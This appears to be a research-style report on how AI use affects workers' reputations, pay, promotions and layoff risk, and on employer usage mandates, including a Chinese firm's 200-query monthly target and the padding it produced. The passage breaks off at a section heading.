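People who use AI judge other users more favorably, at least when hiring. In an experiment by Reif's team, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate did on a visual task. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose non-users, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

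In the game run by Meyers and his colleagues, by contrast, managers who used AI tools still trusted AI users less. The two results are compatible because the managers were judging different things. A manager who uses ChatGPT knows that it can write a good post in seconds. This could make her more willing to hire someone who uses it, but no more willing to believe that the post took half an hour.

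The task also affects how people judge AI users. In the last of the four experiments by Reif's team, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual work, such as taking notes by hand, or digital work, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used ordinary software such as Microsoft Office. For manual work, participants who did not use AI themselves thought that AI users were lazy and a poor fit. For digital work the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the job.

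Using AI to write emails can hurt a manager's standing when the reader expects personal care. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, describes a study in which more than 1,000 professionals judged messages from managers. When a manager had used a little AI, 83% found the message sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the manager had used a lot. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Using AI was especially damaging in messages of congratulation and encouragement. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* adds that people minded AI less in emails that only passed on facts, and that they judged their managers more harshly than themselves for the same amount of AI help.

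An employer can also reduce the penalty by encouraging AI, but press reports of the study by Meyers's team disagree about how much this helps. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that AI users lose trust even where employers encourage AI. Blizovsky reports that they lost trust where the employer merely allowed AI, and both he and Dolan report that the penalty was not statistically significant where the employer explicitly encouraged it. Their version is more likely to be right, because Blizovsky's article includes Bigman's own chart of the results by policy.

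A smaller penalty could remain even where AI is welcome, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. In any case, allowing AI isn't enough, and only about a quarter of US employees say their organisation has even communicated a clear plan for using it. Schilke and Reimann, writing for The Conversation (2025), also suggested that the penalty could soften in workplaces where people see AI use as normal and legitimate, but they had not tested this.

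It is unclear how much a good reputation protects a worker who uses AI. Reif notes that her raters were giving first impressions of people they did not know, so the effect may be weaker between colleagues who have worked together for years. In one version of Almog's experiment, workers still held back from using the AI after learning that the HR specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork. But such an assurance is weaker than years of working together, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reputation built among colleagues would help.

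### How people judge workers who do without AI

In most of these experiments, the non-user is only a comparison, an employee who did the job without help or with ordinary software. In a few, participants are explicitly told that someone does not use AI, and the results depend heavily on who is judging.

Patients seem to prefer doctors who don't use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger people reacted more strongly. Doctors may also think less of colleagues who use AI. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical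 skills.

In the experiment by Reif's team, however, hiring managers who often used AI themselves tended to prefer a candidate who used it daily over one who never did. This is the best evidence in these studies that avoiding AI can harm a person's standing, but the managers knew little else about the candidates and may have valued daily use only as a sign of general ability.

In the early results of *Judging AI at Work*, readers were also more likely to think that women in IT who did not use AI had an unfair advantage. Not using a tool gives a person no obvious advantage, so this looks more like bias against women in IT than a judgement about AI. If the full study finds the same, women in IT may lose standing whether or not they use AI.

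None of these experiments includes an employee who refuses to use AI when her employer wants staff to use it. Colleagues might think her principled, stubborn or afraid of the technology, and their opinion could depend on the reason she gives. A worker who objects that AI invents legal cases may sound more professional than one who prefers the old way of working, even if both do equally good work without it.

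### Who stands out in a given workplace

A contract administrator who drafts letters with a chatbot risks her reputation in an office where the managers don't use AI and have never encouraged it. A colleague who writes his own letters is safer there, as long as people believe that he does. He is more likely to seem behind the times in an office where the managers use AI every day, the employer promotes it and most of the work is routine correspondence. The evidence for her risk is much stronger than the evidence for his, because researchers have tested the penalty for using AI many times and have barely tested a penalty for refusing it.

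Workers can lose standing for using AI even in occupations where it is common. Software engineers were among the first to adopt it, yet in 2025 the engineers in Acar's experiment still gave lower ratings to colleagues who used it. AI agents have spread since then, and in some teams a programmer who writes all their code by hand may already look odd. Repeating the experiment with similar engineers would show whether opinion has changed.

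A worker can also have different reputations with different people in the same firm. Senior people tend to use AI more than junior staff and to write about it more positively. An administrator who uses a chatbot may therefore impress a director, while her closest colleagues think she is cutting corners and stop offering her help. A colleague who avoids it may be the person they all ask for advice, and the director may never hear about that.

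Managers who like AI don't want it everywhere either. Tangermann describes the chief executive of a tech recruiting company whose staff sent her so many obviously AI-written messages that she banned using AI for internal communication. An employee there could lose her boss's goodwill by using AI to write a short message to a colleague, even if the company approved of her using AI for other work.

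## Do workers who avoid AI lose pay, promotions or jobs?

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI at work earn more than people who don't. In a Northern Kentucky University survey of 1,000 workers and students, frequent AI users reported earning $67,525 a year, 28% more than the $52,681 reported by non-users. Frequent users were also more likely to report a raise, and 51% said their performance had improved over the past year, compared with 25% of non-users. *AI is quietly redrawing career paths*, an article in the human resources magazine HRD, treats these gaps largely as a reward for using AI.

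Some or all of the gap could be a selection effect. Students who avoided AI were also more likely to report low grades. HRD takes this as a sign that the advantage of using AI begins before people start work, but stronger students may simply adopt the tools sooner.

### The wage premium for pencils

Economists had a similar dispute about computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work in the 1980s earned more than similar people who did not. The gap seemed to reflect how much employers valued computer skills. But in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar gap for people who used pencils at work, which suggested that computer users might have earned more for other reasons.

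People who use pencils at work earn more because they tend to have office jobs, and perhaps other qualities that employers pay for, not because employers reward knowing how to use a pencil. The same kind of comparison could find a premium for computer use even if computers had no effect on anyone's pay. Computer skills may still have had value, but comparing users with non-users at one moment can't measure it.

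The Kentucky figures have the same weakness. To learn whether AI raised pay, researchers would need to know what frequent users earned before they had AI. If they already earned about 28% more than non-users in 2022, AI has added nothing to the gap.

### Danish workers' pay before and after ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, combined a survey of chatbot use in Denmark with official monthly data on each person's earnings, hours and occupation. In November and December 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, office clerks, lawyers, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave full answers. The pay records run from 2008 to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

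Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without encouragement. Those who used chatbots without encouragement earned about 4% more than the same non-users. Both figures account for differences in occupation, age, gender and experience, but both gaps existed in full before ChatGPT came out.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to see whether the gap had changed. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the main estimates adjust for that trend. They found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and could rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%. An average gain or loss of up to $1,200 a year on a $60,000 salary could have gone undetected.

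People who used chatbots every day, had started by 2023 or said they saved more than an hour a day also saw no detectable change in pay. The same was true of people whose employers offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training together. Results were similar for teachers, whose pay is largely set by collective agreements, and for software developers and marketing staff, who have more room to bargain. The estimates for single occupations are less precise, but none showed a significant effect.

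The workers agreed. When the survey asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no.

Difference-in-differences can miss harm that falls on everyone. If chatbots had lowered pay equally for all accountants, the gap between users and non-users would not have changed. So the researchers also compared non-users at workplaces that encouraged AI with non-users elsewhere, and found that they had done about equally well. The 11 occupations together also kept a steady 20% share of all hours worked and earnings in Denmark. By the end of 2024, then, Danish workers who didn't use chatbots at workplaces that encouraged them had not measurably lost pay.

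Small effects could still exist. The study's previous version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. The 2026 analysis would have detected a 3% rise in pay if employers had passed on the whole saving, but it cannot rule out a 1% rise, which would mean they had passed on a third.

The null result is also limited to a particular period. Most of the workers negotiate pay once a year, so employers had about two chances to reward AI use before the records end. The tools were the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before AI agents spread.

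### How work changed while pay did not

About 43% of the Danish workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and only 6% said it banned them. The share of workers who had ever used a chatbot at work differed greatly between these groups.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
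| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% where the employer did nothing to 18% where it encouraged chatbots and 28% where it did all three.

Similar firms often had very different policies on AI. Age, size, productivity and the other firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard observed explained only 1.3% of the variation in employers' encouragement of AI use within an occupation. Of two accountants with similar careers, one could therefore use AI and the other not because they worked at different firms.

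Ambitious workers may both take up chatbots and earn more, but they do not usually set their employers' chatbot policies. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore ran another test using only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, and they still found no effect on earnings.

Users' duties changed more than their pay. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing said that chatbots had brought them entirely new tasks, compared with 17% to 18% of those whose employers were active. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure that AI was used ethically and within the rules. About a quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace, such as lawyers writing their organisation's AI policy.

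About 4% of non-users also reported extra work because of chatbots, compared with 12% of users even where employers did nothing. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to deal with pupils who used them.

Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers are reorganising work around AI before they change pay or staff numbers. They also suggest that some workers may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting, or may overestimate how much time they save.

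These changes could later affect people who avoid AI, but the Danish data only count new tasks and do not show which lead to better jobs.

### Moves into better-paid occupations

How often people switched occupation was the only outcome in the official records that changed. By December 2024, AI users had increased their hours in their newest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, roughly equivalent to four more people in every 100 moving into a new full-time job. The difference appeared only after ChatGPT's launch and grew steadily, so it probably doesn't just reflect that people inclined to switch occupations are also more likely to try new tools.

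Chatbots may make it easier to change occupation by helping people do work they have little experience of. A clerk who moves into IT support, for example, can ask one how to fix a printer fault that an experienced colleague would recognise. But people could also change occupation first and then turn to a chatbot because they are new to the work. The survey did not record when each person started using one, and Humlum and Vestergaard consider both explanations possible.

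The pattern was strongest in IT support and, less clearly, among office clerks, whose jobs often leave them free to choose their own tools. It was absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of formal education. The pattern was about as strong where employers did nothing as where they encouraged AI, which suggests it depends more on individuals than on firms.

The earnings of AI users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster over the two years than those of other Danes in work. About 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that generally pay more. The 12 points don't measure the effect of AI, because most people in the comparison group had not changed occupation. People often switch for better pay, so non-users who switched may have gained as well.

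Even if AI had caused the whole gain, it would have raised average earnings by only about half a percentage point, since there were four extra movers per 100 users and each gained 12 points (0.04 × 12 ≈ 0.5). That is well within the 2% that the study cannot rule out.

If chatbots do help people change occupation, workers who avoid them could miss such moves even if their employers don't penalize them. For example, a clerk could keep his job, his salary and his manager's good opinion, but miss a move into IT support that a colleague makes with a chatbot's help.

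### Promotions and performance ratings

The Danish results are weak evidence about promotion within a firm, because an effect on promotions could be large for the people concerned and still hardly change average pay. For example, an employer might promote 20 of every 100 non-users and 30 of every 100 users over two years, with a 10% raise for each promotion. Users would be 50% more likely to be promoted, but their average pay would rise by only about 1 percentage point more than non-users' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could not have distinguished that difference from zero.

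Measuring this properly would require a firm's own records of who used AI, how managers rated them and whom they later promoted. No academic study seems to have combined these records yet. *When Less Is More* (2026) uses one company's records of AI queries to study how staff responded to a minimum-use rule, but its main results concern how much they used AI and for what. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, an entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, describes a Stanford project on sales and support workers at a large technology firm. The project covers a rollout in 2024 and 2025 and runs until the end of 2026. The entry notes that little evidence exists on what AI tools do for workers.

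The closest evidence is an internal analysis by Cisco, which makes networking equipment and also sells AI products. Its personnel analysts combined logs from Cisco's own chat assistant and two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Ask Cody, with data on performance, pay, hiring and departures between August 2024 and October 2025.

At Cisco, frequent AI users tended to get slightly higher performance scores. Employees whom managers recommended for promotion used AI 50% more often than the others. AI users were 40% more likely to be on the company's list of people it considered critical to keep, and they spent less time in the same grade. Experiments on the AI-use penalty would suggest the opposite, although Cisco's managers were judging people they knew, in a company that was promoting AI.

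Cisco's published figures show only that AI use and promotion are correlated, though the company says AI "accelerates career growth". Employees recommended for promotion used AI 50% more often than those who were not, but using it more would not necessarily improve an employee's chances. Cisco says it used statistical models but does not publish them or say whether it compared people in the same job and grade.

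Cisco's other reports suggest that the link could arise without AI advancing anyone's career. An excerpt from its 2025 Purpose Report describes high-performing employees as the ones who build AI into their daily work, and some of them may have been heading for promotion anyway. Employees were also twice as likely to use AI if their own leader did, so use may be concentrated in teams that already get more attention and promotions.

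Length of service could also distort the comparison. Employees who had been at Cisco for less than a year were among the heaviest users of AI, as were those who had been there for more than 20 years. New recruits have spent less than a year in their grade whether or not they use AI. Unless the analysts allowed for this, new recruits alone would make users seem to move up faster.

Cisco also reports that AI users stay longer, based on its finding that employees who left had used AI half as often each month as those who stayed. But people who are about to leave may do less of everything in their last months, including using AI.

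Some employers now say they consider AI use when deciding promotions, but only their records would show whom they actually promoted.

### Gallup's figures on laid-off workers

In February 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 US workers, including 660 who were out of work because an employer had cut their job. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, report that 62% of the laid-off group did not use AI, compared with 50% of people in work. Frequent users made up 22% of the laid-off group and 28% of those in work.

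Non-users were about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else to be in the laid-off group: (62 ÷ 50) ÷ (38 ÷ 50) ≈ 1.6. The difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff.

Gallup also used a statistical model to estimate layoff risk for people who used AI at least monthly and people who used it less. Bloomberg's story in The Spokesman-Review, *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, gives the figures for the technology industry, and NDTV, an Indian news channel, gives those for other industries.

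| Predicted risk of layoff | Used AI at least monthly | Used AI less often |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 6% | 18% |
| Other industries | 3% | 5% |

The figures for technology are based on few people. About 13% of the 660 laid-off workers, or roughly 86, had worked in that industry. According to Fortune, Gallup's margin of error was 0.9 percentage points for its full sample, but a percentage based on 86 people could have a margin of about 15 points. The tripled risk could be real, though the true ratio might be considerably smaller or larger than three.

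Gallup also counted only laid-off workers who were still unemployed when it surveyed them, and left out anyone who had already found another job. This could make non-users seem more likely to lose their jobs when they had only taken longer to find new ones. Suppose employers lay off ten of every 100 users and ten of every 100 non-users, and seven of the users and four of the non-users find new jobs before the survey. Gallup would find three users and six non-users out of work, so non-users would seem twice as likely to have lost their jobs.

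That would still matter to non-users, but the explanation would be different. Employers might prefer to hire people who know AI, or users might work in occupations with more vacancies. Neither would mean that managers had singled out non-users when cutting staff.

The timing of AI use is less of a problem. Someone laid off in spring 2025 was describing a time when fewer people used AI, while employees described their use in early 2026. This alone could make laid-off workers look like reluctant users. But Gallup adjusted for the time since the layoff, which should remove at least part of the distortion, and 80% of the laid-off workers had lost their jobs within the past year.

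### How the type of job could explain the gap

Gallup adjusted for industry but not for a person's role within it, which could matter a great deal. For example, a software company might have 500 engineers and 500 support staff, with different rates of AI use and different layoff rates in the two roles. Within each role, it might still lay off AI users and non-users at the same rate.

| | AI users | Non-users | Share laid off | Users laid off | Non-users laid off |
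|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 400 | 100 | 4% | 16 | 4 |
| Support staff | 100 | 400 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Whole company | 500 | 500 | 12% | 36 | 84 |

The company lays off 7.2% of its AI users (36 of 500) and 16.8% of its non-users (84 of 500). Non-users are more than twice as likely to lose their jobs, but none of them is laid off because they avoid AI. Engineers face a 4% risk and support workers a 20% risk, whether or not they use it.

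The gap appears because most non-users are support staff, and the company is cutting support staff. A survey that recorded only workers' industry would put all 1,000 people in the same category, so adjusting for industry would not remove the gap. Comparing engineers only with other engineers would remove it.

If the split were somewhat sharper, with 90% of the engineers and 10% of the support staff using AI, the same layoff rates would give a risk of 5.6% for users and 18.4% for non-users, close to Gallup's 6% and 18% for technology. The type of job could therefore explain the whole difference. But few companies are likely to have a split this sharp, and a milder one would leave part of the gap unexplained.

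Gallup's own data are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Laid-off workers looked much like the rest of the workforce in seniority and broad type of job. For example, 37% of them had held technical or professional positions, the same share as among people in work. But such broad categories can hide important differences, since a software engineer and a technical writer would probably both count as technical or professional staff, and a company could be hiring one while cutting the other.

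Differences between jobs could also hide some of the risk of avoiding AI. A quarter of the laid-off group had worked fully remotely, compared with 13% of people in work. Remote workers mostly have desk jobs, which suit AI, so they probably use it more than average. If so, their layoffs would have added AI users to the laid-off group and narrowed the gap in AI use between the two groups.

Employers also differ. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms' use of GitHub Copilot, found that early adopters were already hiring more workers each month before Copilot came out. Among firms that did not adopt it during the study, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. An employee of a shrinking company might therefore be more likely to lose his job and less likely to have an AI tool because of his employer's fortunes,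 not his own choices.

James and Pendell say that differences in skills, type of role or other unmeasured factors could explain the gap. They still conclude that people who use AI at least monthly "appear more insulated from layoffs". That is a fair description of the data, but it doesn't show that using AI will protect someone's job.

### Losing a job to AI and losing it for avoiding AI

When Gallup asked laid-off workers to explain their job loss in their own words, only 1% mainly blamed AI or automation. Many mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the removal of their role. James and Pendell point out that AI could have influenced these decisions without anyone telling the workers.

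Employers, by contrast, cited AI more often than any other reason for job cuts in May 2026, and it accounted for about 40% of the cuts announced that month, according to The Spokesman-Review. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks such announcements. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are weak, but workers may also not know why their employer chose them for layoffs.

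Even if the employers are right, the people losing their jobs may not be the ones who avoid AI. A company that replaces its translation team with a language model would lay off translators who used AI daily along with those who never used it. A company could also lay off non-users because it thinks they are slower, without AI replacing anyone's job. Gallup's question about the main reason for a layoff would not clearly separate these cases, since a worker might blame AI in the first and a poor performance review in the second.

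The Danish records cover job losses before most of these layoffs. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their survey sample in June 2024 from people still in these occupations, so the survey alone would have missed many who had lost their jobs. They therefore also followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. On average, people from workplaces that came to encourage AI worked as many hours afterwards as people from other workplaces. Those workplaces also kept creating and cutting jobs at the same rate.

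If employers who embraced AI had laid off large numbers of staff by the end of 2024, the Danish analysis would probably have detected it. But it averages over all of a workplace's employees, so it could miss the dismissal of one or two non-users in a large office. It also ends just before the year to February 2026, when 80% of Gallup's laid-off group lost their jobs. The Danish and Gallup results could both be right if employers began to favour AI users during 2025, but Gallup's survey is too weak to show that they did.

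Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, offered two reasons why AI use might affect who loses a job. Frequent users may get more done than their colleagues. Employers may also be looking directly at how often people use AI, for example by counting each person's weekly prompts. Harter thought this would be a mistake, because employees who know their employer is counting may use the tools unnecessarily to raise their numbers.

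## What happens when employers require, count or reward AI use?

Some employers were already doing what Harter warned against, and a few considered how much staff used AI when deciding promotions. A usage mandate is an employer's rule that staff must use AI, often with a count or a minimum. Large companies announced a series of these mandates in 2025 and 2026, and by late 2026 several had loosened or dropped them.

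### Rules for reviews, promotions and pay

In February 2026 the consulting company Accenture told its associate directors and senior managers that it would consider only regular users of its AI tools for leadership roles. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had begun to record some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Accenture's email to staff called use of the tools "a visible input to talent discussions" for that summer's promotions.

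Other companies have made AI use part of reviews, promotions or pay. Burleigh also describes the rules at the accounting firm KPMG, at Meta and at Ring, Amazon's home-security business. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) covers the marketing software company Omnisend, and *Companies push employees to use AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, covers Starbucks.

| Employer | What it announced | What the employer looks at |
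|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Condition for promotion to leadership, 2026 | Regular use of its AI tools |
| KPMG | Part of annual reviews, 2026 | How well staff meet the firm's AI goals |
| Meta | "Core expectation" in reviews, 2026 | "AI-driven impact", such as building tools that save time |
| Ring | Part of every promotion application, 2025 | The applicant's account of how they use AI |
| Omnisend | Raises of 2% to 4% for outstanding users, 2026 | Time and money saved, results, and how widely colleagues take up the method |
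| Starbucks | A quarter of tech employees' bonuses | Department-wide goals that include AI adoption |

Accenture's rule rewards AI use, which a computer can count, while Omnisend's rewards results, which are harder to fake but slower to measure because a person has to assess them. All six policies are announcements of what an employer intends to consider, and managers choosing between two people they know may give AI more or less weight than the policy does.

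Some employers also offer smaller rewards. Korn Ferry's *The ‘Carrot’ Approach to AI* (2025) describes a law firm that will pay each employee $1,000 if the whole firm uses Microsoft's Copilot one million times in a year, and a drug company that gives gift cards to staff who experiment with AI.

It is unclear how many employers actually require AI use. The newsletter AI Central cites a survey of 1,295 US business leaders in which 58% said their company required staff to use AI, and 10% of those said they fired people over it. The survey came from AIResumeBuilder.com, which sells an AI tool and benefits if jobseekers think employers demand AI. The 58% figure is also hard to square with Gallup's finding that most US employees report no clear AI plan from their employer.

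### Warnings of dismissal

A few employers have linked job security to AI use. The Star reports that Accenture and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told staff that failing to embrace AI could harm their careers or even lead to their dismissal. In September 2025 Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the company would be "exiting" people it could not retrain in the skills it needed, according to Burleigh. Those people could include willing AI users whose speciality is no longer in demand, as well as people who refuse to use AI. Neither statement includes the number of people who have lost their jobs for avoiding AI.

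In China, Luo Fuli, who leads the phone maker Xiaomi's work on large language models, said publicly that members of her team who had fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day could resign. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported the remark in *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on usage quotas. Huxiu also reports that companies have laid off workers who had helped to train a reliable AI tool. One employee told the site that they deliberately leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear that it will learn their job.

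### Counts that officially don't matter

HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Amazon had a leaderboard called KiroRank, which scored staff by their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers. The score depended on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and AI companies charge for. "Tokenmaxxing" is office slang for using as many tokens as possible.

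Amazon told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway, and that some ran the AI on trivial tasks to raise their scores. An employee told the technology site 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Even with a promise about formal reviews, managers could still consider token use in other decisions, such as who gets the next good project.

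An employee at Meta built an unofficial leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of AI tokens they used and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend", according to Fortune (2026). Roytburg reports that the total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. A token is roughly four characters, so the average worker's AI tools processed text equal to nearly 200 novels a day. AI agents can process far more text than a person can read or write because they keep working in the background, so a ranking by tokens mostly shows who has the most agents running.

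Some Chinese firms set stricter quotas. Huxiu describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to write more than 80% of its programmers' code and lowers their quarterly ratings if they fall short. Programmers there post screenshots to complain that the system has counted AI-written code as their own. At another company, designers must make over 40% of their images with AI and produce 18 AI stickers a week, twice their earlier workload. They may generate dozens of versions to get one they can use.

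Huxiu also reports that some workers pass off proposals they wrote by hand as AI-generated, because their bosses won't approve them otherwise. People in the experiments on the AI-use penalty did the opposite and hid their use of AI. The article relies partly on employees who used false names, so it is better evidence that such quotas exist than of how common they are.

### A firm that required 200 queries a month

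News reports can show that some workers pad their AI use, but not how much of the total is padding. *When Less Is More*, a September 2026 study by five University of Hong Kong researchers, measured that share at a large Chinese medical-device company. The researchers had the text and time of every query employees sent to the firm's AI assistant in 2025, linked to personnel records.

The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production on March 1, 2025. It ran on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and drew on the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

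On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered everyone in this group to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. By the end of June, after three months, 59.1% had tried it. The rest had not, despite the threat of a fine. The rule applied to everybody at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not prove that it caused the rise. But it probably brought in most of the newcomers, because use had been very low before the rule and rose sharply straight after it.

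Employees who did use the assistant seem to have aimed for 200 queries a month. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or less. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month, but 7% or 8% in the last few days. People who used the assistant only when their work called for it would have had no reason to stop at 200 or to rush before the deadline.

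The researchers then classified employees' queries and found that 31% were repeated or unrelated to the person's job. They counted a query as repeated if it was identical to one the same person had sent earlier in the month, and used a language model to judge whether each query was related to the person's job. The model's labels agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries.

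The true share of padding could be higher, because someone who asked the same work question twice in different words would not count as repeating it. It could also be lower, since a beginner who asks the assistant to plan a holiday may be learning how it works, and people sometimes repeat a question because the first answer was bad.

### What happened when the target fell to 100

Branches told headquarters that the 200 queries took too much time, and in July the company halved the target. It announced the change in a memo, not a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the new target in July and eight more did so by December. The other 15 enforced the old target through the end of the year.

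This confusion let the researchers use a difference-in-differences design to compare branches that had switched to 100 with branches that still required 200. Before the change, the branches that switched had used AI somewhat more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and AI use in the two groups had followed similar trends.

Lowering the target cut the average employee's queries by about 29 a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Other work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which could be due to chance.

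| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals that matched the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Monthly totals more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Employees still aimed for the target, but more of them carried on after reaching it. Queries most closely tied to a person's job rose by 11.5 a month.

The small average change in work-related queries combines two larger, opposite changes. When the target fell, employees who had been sending close to 200 queries a month cut about 59, about 20 of them work-related. The rest sent about as many queries as before, but replaced around 13 repeated or off-task ones with about 14 work-related ones. The higher target had therefore probably produced some real use among people who were just meeting it. Staff who had tried the assistant before any rule existed cut about 38 repeated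 or off-task queries, which suggests that people who were already interested in AI had been padding their counts too.

### Why did sales rise?

The researchers could measure individual results only for about 500 salespeople in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7% after the target fell, compared with salespeople in branches that still required 200 queries. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch. With so few branches, though, the true gain could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

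The time saved on padding can't easily explain a gain that large. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would save less than half an hour if each took a minute. In a separate analysis, each such query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales in the same month, so removing 28 of them would account for a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the total.

Something else would have to explain the remainder. Salespeople may have used the assistant better, or the rush to send queries at the end of the month may have interfered with closing deals. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. The researchers suggest similar explanations, apart from chance, but their data can't separate them.

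The study is strong evidence that most of the use that disappeared when this firm cut its target from 200 to 100 was empty. It cannot show whether 100 was the best target, whether no target would have been better, or whether employees acted on the answers they got. It also did not measure performance ratings, promotions or standing with colleagues, so it doesn't show whether people who missed the target fell behind in their careers.

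### How a count treats reluctant workers

A rule like this gives workers who avoid AI out of habit a reason to try it, and they may find that it helps. More than 40% of the medical-device firm's employees first used the assistant in the three months after the rule began.

A usage target works less well for someone who has tried AI and found little use for it. Suppose a contract administrator finds 40 good uses a month, mostly looking up regulations, and prefers to write his own letters. With a target of 200, he can accept a warning and then fines, send 160 pointless queries, or let the AI write letters that he would have written better. The last choice also takes away the practice that maintains his skill.

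If a pointless query takes a minute, 160 of them take 2 hours and 40 minutes, and someone with no use for the tool would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on 200. That is about 2% of a 160-hour month. The fine was also about 2% of average pay, but workers who pad their query counts during working hours lose no pay, so most would rather pad than be fined, and the employer pays for the wasted hours.

A colleague who uses AI 180 times a month for real work can reach the target of 200 with only 20 pointless queries. The firm's records would show 200 for both employees, and a manager could no longer tell from the count who relies on AI and who is just meeting the target. Roytburg links this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the manager also uses the count in reviews, an employee who pads his total will look better than an honest one who sends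 150 useful queries.

Workers can inflate their AI use most easily when employers measure it crudely. Logging in takes a few seconds, and an agent can use up tokens overnight. Ring's written explanations and Omnisend's savings take more effort to invent, though Huxiu reports that some Chinese employees make up stories about what they achieved with AI. The software company that ordered its developers to double their output set a target for work instead of AI use, which at least lets them meet it without AI if they can.

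### The case for requiring AI

Employers have reasonable grounds to require AI use. Learning a new tool takes time before it helps, so people with deadlines put it off. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's leaderboard but told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. In the first month at the medical-device firm, fewer than one in six employees used a free tool built for their own work, which supports his view.

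A requirement can also solve a coordination problem. If everyone on a team has to learn the tool, the team can reorganise shared work, such as the meetings that Copilot users could not shorten alone. Clients may also expect workers to use AI. Accenture told Burleigh that it needs the latest tools to serve its clients, and a consultant who advises companies on AI without using it would struggle to convince them.

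Mandates might also protect AI users from their colleagues' disapproval, since workers who were told to use a tool are less likely to look as if they are cutting corners. In experiments by Meyers and his co-authors, explicit encouragement from the employer seemed to shrink the trust penalty. However, those experiments tested encouragement, and a quota could have a different effect if managers suspect that staff are using AI only to meet it.

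Some executives think the gains from AI justify almost any cost. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending an amount equal to his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. This is one exceptional engineer, and the estimate comes from an executive whose company has invested heavily in AI. Bosworth and Luria would probably agree that AI can help, but employers who set a target for everyone assume that ordinary employees have comparable uses for it.

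Huxiu points out that employers that sell AI have a further motive, because a tool is easier to sell if the company's own staff use it. That makes sense for the company, but it doesn't mean the tool suits every job.

### Two ways of introducing the same tool

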